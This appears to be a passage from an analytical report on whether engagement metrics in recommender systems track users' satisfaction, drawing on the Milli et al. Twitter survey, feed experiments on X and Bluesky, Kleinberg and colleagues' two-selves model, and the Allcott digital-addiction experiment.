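| Fixed mixture of both | 42.7% | 9.8% | −10.2% |
| Diversity with a minimum relevance | 51.7% | 7.8% | +4.4% |
| Diversity matched to the listener's taste for it | 15% | 21.2% | +12.1% |

Matching diversity to the listener did best, even though it reduced relevance more than twice as much as the fixed mixture did. Variety, like scrolling, seems to be good for some people and bad for others, and applying one rule to everyone hides this. But these are estimates from past data, and the researchers don't explain in the slides how they measured satisfaction. If they inferred it from listening, the table compares one kind of behaviour with another.

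Robinson asked listeners directly about diversity in music recommendations for a University of Waterloo thesis, *People know how diverse their music recommendations should be; why don't we?*. Listeners had a clear idea of what diversity meant to them, and accuracy metrics did not capture how satisfied they were with a list as a whole. Filtering the recommendations by genre before making the list more diverse could increase their satisfaction. Listeners evidently appreciate some kinds of variety and not others, and a single diversity score may not distinguish between them.

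## What do academic studies find when they ask users directly?

Academic researchers rarely have access to a platform's survey data, but they can recruit users and ask them. The most detailed public study of this kind found that Twitter users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the site's engagement ranking to the newest tweets from accounts they followed. For political tweets, they preferred the newest ones. Researchers have since run experiments that changed people's feeds for weeks, but these have mostly measured political attitudes, emotions or well-being rather than satisfaction with the feed.

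### How the Twitter study worked

Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American adults through a site that pays people for online tasks for their study *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025). Participants used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. In February 2023, they installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their personalized timeline while hiding the page from them. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

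Two or three tweets usually appeared in both sets, so each person judged about 18 different tweets, in random order. People could take part up to four times and completed 1,730 usable surveys.

For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. This is an item-level survey, but the question is about future tweets, so it is closer to Meta's question about returning for similar posts than to a question about satisfaction. Someone can be glad to have read about an earthquake and not want more tweets like that. In the paper, this question comes after others about anger and political hostility. If the survey used that order, people may have answered more critically than they would in a one-tap survey.

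### All tweets and political tweets

| | Chronological | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **All tweets** | | |
| Wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| Indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% |
| Unwanted | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| **Political tweets** | | |
| Wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Indifferent | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| Unwanted | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Across all tweets, the engagement ranking raised the average score by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.02), or about two more wanted tweets per hundred. Among political tweets, it lowered the average score by 0.18 standard deviations (p = 0.005). Both results remain statistically significant after correction for the 26 outcomes the researchers tested.

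The standard deviation here is about 0.36 points and measures how much people's averages over a whole timeline differ. Single answers vary about twice as much, so the effects would be only about 0.03 and −0.09 standard deviations in a survey that asks each person about one video.

The result for all tweets includes the political ones, so the ranking must have done better with everything else. The published figures imply that roughly a quarter of the tweets in each timeline were political. Subtracting the unwanted share from the wanted share gives a net score, which fell from 44 to 34 for political tweets. For the rest, it would have risen from about 51 to 57. The small overall gain therefore combines a moderate gain and a larger loss. (Cunningham and colleagues cite the 0.18 as if people had rated political tweets lower than other tweets, but it compares political tweets in the two timelines.)

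Anger is a plausible reason for the loss, though Milli and colleagues didn't test whether it caused the lower scores. Participants saw anger in 62% of the political tweets that the ranking chose, compared with 52% of those in the chronological timeline, and the ranked ones also made them angrier. People may reply to a tweet because it annoys them, and the system then shows them more tweets like it. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg similarly wrote, in a 2018 post that Cunningham and colleagues quote, that people engage more with content close to the limit of what the site allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

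#### Much more use, hardly more wanted

In an experiment, Twitter had kept some users on a chronological timeline since 2016. A 2022 paper cited by Cunningham and colleagues reported that these users saw about 38% fewer tweets per day than users with the engagement-ranked timeline. Ranking by engagement greatly increased how much people used Twitter but barely changed how often they wanted the tweets they saw.

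The additional use may still have had value. Suppose a user sees 100 tweets a day with the engagement ranking and 62 without it. At the rates in the study, the ranked feed contains about 65 wanted tweets and 13 unwanted ones, while the chronological feed contains about 39 wanted and 8 unwanted. A measure like YouTube's valued watch time would be two-thirds higher for the ranked feed. Whether the user is better off depends on what else they would have done with the time, which the survey didn't cover. The two sets of figures also come from different users in different years.

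Among the first ten tweets in the ranked timeline, people didn't want the higher-ranked ones significantly more than the lower-ranked ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that predicted engagement is a poor guide to what people want, because all ten had ranked above a very large number of other tweets and their predicted engagement may not have differed much.

#### What else could explain the results

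Elon Musk's tweets complicate the comparison. They appeared 1,387 times in the ranked timelines, about 8% of all tweets there, and 151 times in the chronological ones. The next most common account in the ranked timelines appeared 295 times. During the study, the news site Platformer alleged that Twitter had changed its code to boost Musk's tweets, which he denied. If the allegation was true and people wanted his tweets less than others, the study makes ranking by engagement look worse than it was.

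Accounts that post constantly fill the chronological feed, so it isn't a neutral baseline either. Reuters and *The New York Times* appeared in it most often. Such a feed should be fairly easy to improve on, so an overall gain of two wanted tweets per hundred seems small.

The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey (53% vs. 33% were under 35) and more likely to be Democrats (56% vs. 43%). A sample with more Republicans might have reacted differently to the political tweets that Twitter was promoting in early 2023.

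### Ranking by what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build another timeline. They ranked each person's tweets by whether that person wanted more like them, broke ties at random and kept the top ten. In a second version, they took half a point off any tweet expressing hostility towards the opposing political side. A wanted but hostile tweet scored 0.5, below other wanted tweets and above any that the person was indifferent to.

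| Average | Chronological | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Tweets hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |

The jump to 0.89 was inevitable, since the same answers were used to select the tweets and to judge the result. No platform could match it without knowing every user's opinion of every tweet in advance. But it does show how much improvement over the chronological feed was possible, and the engagement ranking had achieved only about 5% of that.

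The changes in emotion are more informative because the researchers didn't select for them. Compared with the engagement ranking, the tweets people wanted made them happier and less angry. They still made people slightly angrier than the chronological timeline did, perhaps because about half of the candidate tweets came from the engagement ranking.

Ranking by stated preference reduced political hostility mostly by removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 33% of political tweets, compared with 34% under the engagement ranking, so people evidently wanted to see some of them. As a side effect, the timeline contained a larger share of tweets from the reader's own side than either of Twitter's timelines. It didn't significantly change how readers felt about the two sides compared with the engagement ranking.

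By contrast, a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. One explanation is that people favour their own race or religion partly by reflex, and would rather not, but favour their own political side deliberately. If so, surveys can correct only for biases that users would rather not have.

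The hostility penalty removed much of the side effect, cutting the share of political tweets that attacked the other side by half, to 17%. Users wanted the resulting tweets just as much. This was possible because users said they wanted about 11 of their 18 tweets on average, so many had more wanted tweets than there were places to fill. Satisfying users and reducing hostility conflicted very little in this sample, but someone had to decide that hostility was worth reducing. YouTube made a similar choice when it let trained evaluators overrule its satisfaction surveys on borderline videos.

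All of these timelines draw on about 18 tweets per person. The study can't show whether a stated-preference ranking with a larger pool would select civil tweets from the other side that people would be happy to see, or ten tweets that flatter their opinions.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Milli and colleagues asked people about a few tweets at a single point in time. Other researchers have changed what people see for weeks, which better tests how they feel about a service as a whole.

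For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to keep either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being. The well-being measure drew on questions about life satisfaction, which depends far more on health, money and family than on the order of posts in an app. Participants could therefore have become happier or unhappier with X itself without a detectable change in well-being.

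*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes two experiments that used a browser extension to change people's feeds. One showed people fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, and the other showed them more. People who saw fewer reported about 5 points less anger and about 4 points less sadness while using the feed. People who saw more reported increases of similar size. Neither change affected how calm or excited they felt, and the effects on emotions were no longer detectable after the experiment. The number of daily sessions didn't change measurably (1.49 compared with 1.53 in the experiment that showed fewer such posts). A company that measured only sessions would have had no reason to choose between these feeds, although they left people in different moods. Being less angry isn't the same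 as being more satisfied, since some people may value news that makes them angry.

The experiment closest to this report's question took place on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was chronological. The third limited the influence of people who post very often, showed fewer posts likely to be toxic and favoured posts likely to lead to constructive discussion. Participants answered a survey every week.

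After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. This is a rare case of a ranking change raising a user-level measure of satisfaction. The university's announcement doesn't give the size of the difference, and reports it only for the weeks after the election, when the engagement feed was amplifying moral outrage and political posts most strongly.

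The experiment is less informative about whether engagement tracks enjoyment, because the engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. The researchers' ranking may have been worse at raising engagement than those of large companies, which have far more data and have refined their systems over many years. The ranking could also have raised something the announcement doesn't mention, such as time spent reading.

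### Films and news

Studies of this kind are also scarce outside social media. MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation website, is useful to researchers because its users routinely rate films they have seen. Zhao, Harper, Adomavicius and Konstan (2018) ran an experiment there comparing recommenders trained on behaviour with ones trained on ratings. Sun, Akella and colleagues cite it in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) for the point that engagement can be positive or negative, and that both kinds affect a user's overall experience.

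Before running a later experiment on the same site, Sun and colleagues interviewed 17 active users. Some described "stocking", which meant saving a batch of films in one session, watching them over the following weeks or months, and coming back when they ran out. For these users, a very successful visit leads to a long absence, so a recommender judged by how soon people return would score better if it suggested only one good film at a time.

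The researchers then added a row of more varied recommendations to the home page for some users. Others also got a slider for choosing how varied the films should be. Access to broader recommendations improved both engagement and general satisfaction, though variety suited some people better than others, as it did with Spotify's listeners. Satisfaction depended partly on how much control users had and which interface they preferred. Of the 16 interviewees who discussed narrow recommendations, 12 had felt at some point that theirs were too narrow, but most of those with a clear opinion didn't mind.

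Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) write in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* that most news recommendation research tests models on past data, and comparatively few studies ask users. To make such studies easier, the researchers have built POPROX, which has emailed subscribers a personalized selection of Associated Press articles since January 2025. Subscribers have already agreed to take part in research, so scientists can change the recommendations and survey the same readers about them.

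Subscribers also rate their interest in 14 broad topics, so the system can combine their stated preferences with their clicks. Higley and colleagues found little published guidance on how to balance the two. They still rely largely on reading the recommendations to judge whether they seem right.

### What a correlation of 0.2 implies

Academic studies can compare feeds, but companies have far more data on how well a signal predicts what people say about a single item. The best public figure comes from one platform at the 2024 workshop, which reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between its models' predictions and survey answers, though it could get higher correlations in some cases.

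Suppose 80% of answers are "satisfied", and a platform sorts videos into a better and a worse half by predicted satisfaction. If the correlation between a video's half and the user's answer is 0.2, about 88% of answers in the better half are "satisfied", compared with 72% in the worse half. That is useful for ranking, since even a weak signal helps a lot when a platform picks only a few videos from many, but it is a poor guide to how one person felt about one video.

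The figure also implies a limit on how well any single engagement signal can predict users' answers. Such models combine many inputs, including predicted engagement, and a well-trained model should do at least as well as its best input, because it could give the others no weight. On a platform where the full model's predictions correlate with the answers at 0.2, predicted likes, clicks or watch time should each reach about 0.2 at most.

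This limit applies to predictions made before someone watches. What the person then does may be a better sign of satisfaction. For example, if predicted watch time correlates with actual watch time at 0.5, and actual watch time correlates with satisfaction at 0.4, the prediction would correlate with satisfaction at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, assuming it has no other connection to satisfaction. So a correlation of 0.2 for the model doesn't rule out a correlation of 0.4 for watch time itself. But a recommender has to choose before the person watches, so it can use only the prediction, which is the weaker sign.

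The figure may also be lower because platforms survey people about items they have seen, after the ranking has removed most low-scoring items. Suppose a model's predictions correlate with satisfaction at 0.4 across all candidates, but vary only half as much among the items shown. Under the usual assumption of a straight-line relationship with constant scatter, the correlation among the items shown would be only 0.21. People also answer carelessly or press the wrong button, which no model can predict.

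Even so, a correlation of 0.2 might have been enough to beat Twitter's ranking. Choosing at random from each participant's 18 or so tweets would have given an average score of about 0.52, and choosing with perfect knowledge gave 0.89. A model with a correlation of 0.2 might achieve roughly a fifth of the gain from random to perfect choice, for an average of 0.59, compared with 0.53 for the engagement ranking. The estimate is rough, and it is too high if the correlation comes partly from predicting which users give higher ratings overall, which doesn't help to rank tweets for one person.

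Several platforms at the workshop had also found that the same model worked better for some subjects and users than for others, citing cats and politics as an example. The Twitter results suggest that engagement ranking helped with most subjects but did harm with politics. A platform could therefore have a respectable overall correlation and still choose badly on the subject people feel most strongly about.

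### Why overall satisfaction rarely moves

Two platforms said at the workshop that they used surveys about satisfaction with the whole product to evaluate launches or longer-term progress, even though most ranking changes barely affect the answers.

One reason is that a change's effect is diluted across the whole feed. If a change replaces one in twenty of the posts a person sees, and raises the share they want among those from 60% to 70%, the share they want in the whole feed rises by only half a percentage point. People rating the service as a whole also think about advertisements, their friends and anything that annoyed them that day.

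Even Facebook's largest changes had little measurable effect on user-reported satisfaction. In 2018, it reorganized its feed around what it called meaningful social interactions. In one long-running test, this increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, according to internal documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues. In other large tests, the effects on satisfaction were barely significant or not significant. According to one document, such measures were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

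If a third of users normally choose the highest rating, a test needs about 1.3 million answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.5% relative increase in that share. At a response rate of 2%, a company would have to survey more than 60 million people per group.

Milli and colleagues could detect a small effect with 806 people because each person judged tweets from both timelines, so differences between people largely cancelled out. If each person had rated only one timeline, the study would have needed roughly 2,500 people per group for the same precision. Researchers can't easily use this design to measure overall satisfaction, because nobody can use two versions of a service for the same month. They could switch people from one version to the other, but habits and opinions from the first month would carry over into the second.

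Ranking changes affect broader outcomes such as well-being and polarization even less, typically by under 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Even a change this small can involve many people. If 80% of a service's 100 million users are satisfied with their lives, a fall of 0.05 standard deviations would lower that share by two percentage points, moving two million people from satisfied to dissatisfied.

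A null result can't settle arguments about harm. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the published estimate and p-value imply that switching to X's algorithm could have changed their index of low well-being by anything from about −0.04 to +0.10 standard deviations. This range includes no effect, a slight benefit, and a harm twice as large as the effects platforms usually see, so neither critics nor X can cite the study as evidence of whether the algorithm makes people unhappy.

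The same uncertainty affects claims that a change helped users. If a company starts ranking by predicted survey answers and overall satisfaction stays flat, the change may have failed, or it may have helped too little to measure. An average can also hide a larger effect on a few people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% average change may be a 10% change for a tenth of users.

Answers to specific questions change more readily than answers to broad ones. Hiding the number of likes on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no detectable effect on general well-being. In 2022, Facebook used taps on the small X in the corner of posts to predict what people would dislike, and included these predictions in its ranking. Ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3%. These results are better evidence about the experiences each change targeted than about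 overall satisfaction.

Platforms often keep a group of users on an older version of the system for six to twelve months while everyone else receives each new feature. Comparing satisfaction between the two groups measures the combined effect of the changes. For example, if twenty launches each lower satisfaction by 0.01 standard deviations, a separate test of any one would probably show no clear effect. But if the effects add up, the total loss is 0.2 standard deviations, which the comparison could detect with about 400 answers per group.

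## Why does the link hold in some cases and fail in others?

Compared with a newest-first feed, ranking by engagement gave Twitter users slightly more of the tweets they wanted overall but did worse on politics. The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues offers an explanation for mixed results like this. In this model, people watch for longer when they value what they see, but also when they find it hard to stop. The range of content a platform can choose from determines which of these happens when it optimizes engagement. An experiment on self-control suggests that about a third of social media use goes beyond what people would have chosen in advance. Surveys can help identify such use, but they have gaps too, and a platform that optimizes predicted survey answers is still optimizing a proxy.

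### Two catalogues with identical sessions

The first section introduced the model's two probabilities. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability q, and the impulsive self takes the next one regardless with probability p. Kleinberg and colleagues call q the "span" of the content and p its "moreishness". Two more parameters describe what the user gains:

- v, the value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more
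- W, what the user could gain elsewhere in the time an item takes

An average session has 1/(1 − q) wanted items (the sum 1 + q + q² + …) and p/(1 − p) unwanted ones (the sum p + p² + …). Each wanted item brings a net benefit of v − W, and each unwanted one costs W. This gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

Utility here means how well off the user's reflective self judges them to be. Someone who expects negative utility doesn't open the app.

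Compare two invented catalogues, one of woodworking lessons and one of street pranks, with v = 4 and W = 1 in both.

| | Woodworking | Pranks |
|---|---|---|
| Span (q) | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Moreishness (p) | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Wanted items per session | 10 | 4 |
| Unwanted items per session | 3 | 9 |
| Session length | 13 | 13 |
| Net utility | 27 | 3 |

The averages match because the values of p and q are swapped. The whole distribution of session lengths is also the same, so five-item sessions, for example, make up the same share of the total in both catalogues. A platform therefore couldn't tell from session lengths which catalogue served people better, however many sessions it recorded.

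The platform could learn something from who opens the app. For a user whose alternatives are worth 1.3 instead of 1, the woodworking catalogue still has a net utility of 23, but the prank catalogue's is −0.9, so that user stays away from the prank catalogue. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the number of users alongside session length, since long sessions among a shrinking group of users are a warning sign.

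### Why the range of content matters

A platform changes p, q and v only indirectly, through which topics, formats or creators it favours. It sees how long people stay but never observes the parameters themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations of p, q and v that the available content can produce the "content manifold".

Longer sessions mean better-off users if a platform can only move towards content with greater value and span, but if it can only move towards more moreish content, every additional item is unwanted. With no moreishness, the prank catalogue would have sessions of 4 items and a net utility of 12. As moreishness (p) rises to 12/13, sessions grow to 16 items and utility falls to zero. If p rises any further, the user quits and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing session length in such a catalogue always leaves the user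 with zero utility, because the platform can lengthen sessions as long as the user still gets any net benefit.

Most real content probably lies between these extremes, since tempting things are often enjoyable too. Suppose q is 0.75, W is 1, and value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 4p.

| Moreishness (p) | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 13 |
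| 0.9 | 13 | 9.4 |
| 0.95 | 23 | 0.2 |
| 0.96 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

Every change that lengthens sessions helps the user up to seven items and harms the user after that. A company that had tested only changes up to that point would find a very strong correlation between engagement and satisfaction, but could be badly wrong to rely on it for later changes.

Engagement can be a poor guide to satisfaction even when users don't watch on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and a lower value. Suppose one creator explains a repair in two videos worth 6 each, and another spreads it over eight videos worth 2 each. If the time spent on each video is worth 1 elsewhere (W = 1) and there is no impulsive viewing, the net utilities are 10 and 8. On reflection, the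 user would choose to watch every video in either series, but the worse series gets four times the engagement.

Engagement is a good guide to user utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, if moreishness (p) never exceeds 0.1, value (v) is always within 0.1 of 3, and the best content for users leads to sessions of ten items, then by the paper's formula maximizing engagement loses at most 2.3, about an eighth of the utility users could have had. These conditions are hard to meet on an open video site, where value can vary enormously.

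*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a paper on Netflix, models a more favourable case. Each user has one best title, and a poor recommender often shows a popular default instead. A better recommender raises engagement by leading more people to their own best title, which makes them more likely to watch something. This result follows from the model's assumptions, so it shows how the link can hold but doesn't establish that it does at Netflix.

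The interface also affects whether the link holds. Autoplay makes the same videos harder to stop watching because it gives users fewer chances to reflect on whether to continue. Showing more thumbnails can also make it harder to stop. If each one independently has a 10% chance of tempting the user, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five thumbnails and 65% with ten. More thumbnails also make it easier to find something good, so some increase is worthwhile. The number that maximizes engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues found an exception.

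### Using surveys to find out which case applies

Because survey answers are scarce, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a modest number of them to check whether the plentiful behavioural data are a good guide to user satisfaction. Their simplest check is to correlate engagement with survey scores across changes to the platform. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower survey scores, the platform should rely less on engagement.

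Another check asks people at the end of a session how worthwhile it was, then compares short sessions with long ones. In the two invented catalogues, the average utility of a session of a given length would be:

| Items in session | Woodworking | Pranks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 17.7 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 42.1 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 100.1 | −16.1 |

A 20-item session contains 15.5 wanted items on average in the woodworking catalogue but 5.5 in the prank catalogue, where long sessions mostly come from the impulsive self. Researchers could therefore distinguish the catalogues by surveying users, but not by measuring session length. In general, utility eventually rises with session length if q is greater than p and eventually falls if p is greater than q.

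This check describes the current catalogue and doesn't show what a change would do. Longer woodworking sessions are better, but raising the moreishness of that catalogue from 0.75 to 0.9 would lengthen the average session from 13 items to 19 and reduce its utility from 27 to 21. Comparing sessions has the same weakness as comparing items before and after autoplay.

A platform can also ask people how much time they want to spend and subtract this from the time they do spend. Researchers call the difference regretful use. It would be 3 items per session for woodworking and 9 for pranks. It works as a warning but not as a target, because people who never open the app have no regretful use. In the catalogue where value rises with moreishness, regretful use is also zero at p = 0, but utility is only 4. At p = 0.75, people see 3 unwanted items and utility is 13.

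Suggesting breaks is a way to test, without a survey, whether people are watching on impulse. In the model, a break is an item with no value and no moreishness that leaves the user's interest intact. If breaks replaced one item in ten, sessions in the catalogue where p is 0.9 would shorten from 13 items to about 9, including breaks, and utility would rise from 9.4 to 13.7. Sessions in the catalogue where p is zero would barely change. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, they were probably watching on impulse.

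### How much use reflects poor self-control

Nobody has published estimates of p and q for a real platform, but an experiment has estimated how much less people would use social media if they had perfect self-control. For *Digital Addiction* (2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. In 2020, an app on the participants' Android phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

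For three weeks, the economists paid some randomly chosen participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. They reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. Using the apps less had made people want them less, which is evidence of habit formation.

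A separate, randomly assigned group could set daily time limits for each app, and most couldn't immediately override a limit once they reached it. Nobody paid them to use the feature, yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits until the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group's average use was 22 minutes a day (16%) lower. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they valued every minute on these apps.

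The economists then combined the results in a model. They assumed that the limits removed all self-control problems, so the direct effect of those problems was 22 minutes a day. This assumption is cautious because people may also have given in to temptation within their limits. Habit formation increases the effect over time, since more use today raises demand tomorrow. In the model, self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day in the long run, or 31% of use.

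In the invented catalogues, 23% of woodworking items and 69% of prank items were unwanted. The estimate would put these apps between the two, much closer to woodworking. The comparison is loose because Allcott and colleagues model daily use instead of separate sessions.

Individuals also differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, so for them time spent may be a reasonable sign of value.

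A service can be good overall even if some of its use is unwanted. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each user about $4.62 over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year for all American social media users. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. Paying participants to cut back raised an index of their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better, but happiness and life satisfaction didn't change significantly.

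The 31% figure is uncertain, partly because participants chose to join the study, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use. Weighting the sample to resemble American adults raised the estimate. Short videos have also become far more popular since 2020, and according to the brief, they may be among the most engaging features of social media.

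More importantly for recommenders, 31% is a share of all use, not of the use that a new design adds. Even if people want 69% of their current viewing, they could want all or none of the next ten minutes that an experiment adds. The brief makes a related distinction between engaging features, which people would choose in advance, and addictive features, which they would rather not have. Both increase time spent, but take-up of time limits could help to tell them apart. If more people adopt limits as a platform raises engagement, Kleinberg and colleagues would take this as a sign that the additional engagement is making users worse off.

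### Inferring value from return visits

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural signals mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially where data are plentiful. If so, platforms have the most data on what tempts people, and they should look for behaviour that involves more thought.

Return visits are the obvious candidate. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta, propose inferring what people value from when they come back. They assume that a tempting session makes the user want to return soon, but only briefly, while a valuable session has a weaker and longer-lasting effect. Each past session adds two terms to the rate at which the user opens the app:

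visit rate = baseline + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)]

Here t is the time since that session, α₁ measures how tempting its content was to this user, and α₂ measures how valuable it was. The effect of temptation decays at rate β₁, which is larger than the rate β₂ for value.

The paper's simulations use decay rates of β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. If α₁ and α₂ are both 0.3, temptation adds 1.2 to the visit rate immediately after the session and value adds 0.3. One unit of time later, temptation adds only 0.02 and value adds 0.11. Over the long run, each effect directly produces 0.3 additional visits on average, so only their timing distinguishes them. A platform that only counted visits would treat a tempting session and a valuable one as equally good. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this problem, warning that a company could raise its number of daily users by making sessions more moreish.

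They prove that their method can recover both sets of tastes if the decay rates differ and some other conditions hold. One is that the content people see doesn't depend on when they visited before, which is doubtful for recommenders that update after every visit. In simulations, ranking by the recovered values gave users nearly all the utility available. Ranking by temptation and value together achieved only about half of that when the two conflicted slightly. But the simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, so these results don't show that real users behave that way.

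The method may also need a lot of data. In the test that varied the decay rates, the researchers generated about a million visits for a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to make that many. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users, which would help but make the results somewhat less personalized.

When both effects faded at the same rate, the method could no longer separate temptation from value. The self-control experiment suggests this could happen in practice, because participants whom the economists had paid to cut back were still using the apps less several weeks later. Habits can therefore affect visits for a long time. They aren't necessarily bad, since people also form habits around things they value, but a visit out of habit is hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately leave long-term addiction out of their model.

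Google has tested a more practical approach, which uses early behavior to predict who will become a frequent user. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) studied two million occasional users of a very large platform, of whom only 2.3% had become frequent users five months later. The best early predictors included the variety of topics people watched and the time between their visits to the home page. Even so, among people with similar initial activity, the model's AUC was only 0.57 to 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

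The researchers then changed the reward of a live recommender, multiplying the usual reward for each watched item by e^(5 × increase in variety). An item that raised the variety measure by 0.1 therefore got a 65% larger reward. Users visited more often and a measure of "overall enjoyment" rose, and both gains grew during the test. In another test, rewarding items that preceded a quick return to the home page increased visits and "satisfied consumptions". These results are encouraging, but the researchers don't explain how Google measured enjoyment or satisfaction, and they assume that people whose experience improves will visit more often. That assumption needs support from surveys, which Meta's one-day test of "worth your time" answers didn't provide.

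*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) adds a reason why a platform might want shorter sessions. In its model, people visit more often after recommendations they find useful and less often after poor ones, but their interest declines if they consume too much at once. A break can therefore reduce viewing in the current session but lead the user to return more often.

Users may also try to train the recommender by ignoring things they find tempting. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self decides for how long. Whether users can steer the algorithm depends on how much they care about the future. In a simple illustration, a user who skips a tempting clip gives up 1 unit of value now and gains 0.3 on every later visit. Skipping is worthwhile for someone who values each visit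 at more than 77% of the one before it. If the algorithm responds less and the gain is only 0.1, the threshold rises to 91%. An impatient user will watch the clip, and the recommender will learn to show more like it.

### What survey answers leave out

A survey moves the decision to a calmer moment, but perhaps only a slightly calmer one. Kuaishou asks its question while the video is still playing, when the viewer may still be acting on impulse. Someone might tap "satisfied" during a prank video and a week later remember only having gone to bed at two. Someone else might give a slow documentary a lukewarm rating and then talk about it all week.

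Later answers aren't necessarily better. People forget most short clips within days, and someone who regrets an evening may unfairly mark down everything they watched. An early version of YouTube's survey asked about videos from the past week, but YouTube hasn't published how those answers differed from immediate ones. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. This is a reasonable starting point, but it is a judgement about what is good for a person, which data can't settle.

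Satisfaction also doesn't show whether a video is true, as YouTube found with conspiracy theories, or how it affects people other than the viewer. A prank video may delight its viewers and humiliate the person in it. Network effects widen the gap between users' satisfaction and the effect on everyone. The 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues cites research by Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), in which users reported benefiting from social media when the researchers considered them in isolation, but the total effect was negative once they included harm to non-users.

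Suppose every student in a class would be best off if nobody used a certain app. Each would lose 5 points of well-being if everyone used it, but 10 by being the only one without it. Each student therefore keeps the app and could truthfully say on a satisfaction survey that having it is better than not having it, even though the whole class would prefer that it didn't exist. Better sampling or prediction would not reveal this, because the survey question is about one person's use and the harm comes from everyone's.

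### When survey predictions become the target

One could argue that ranking by predicted survey answers replaces one bad target with another. Picking the highest predictions still favors videos whose ratings the model overestimates, and video makers then learn what earns good ratings. They might ask for five stars, flatter the audience or put the best moment where the survey usually appears, while the platform can claim that its users are satisfied.

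Average satisfaction can also rise because dissatisfied users leave. If 80 of 100 users are satisfied and the other 20 leave, the satisfaction rate rises to 100% even though the service hasn't improved for anyone. Average regretful use can fall for the same reason. A total, such as valued watch time, avoids this problem but favours long videos.

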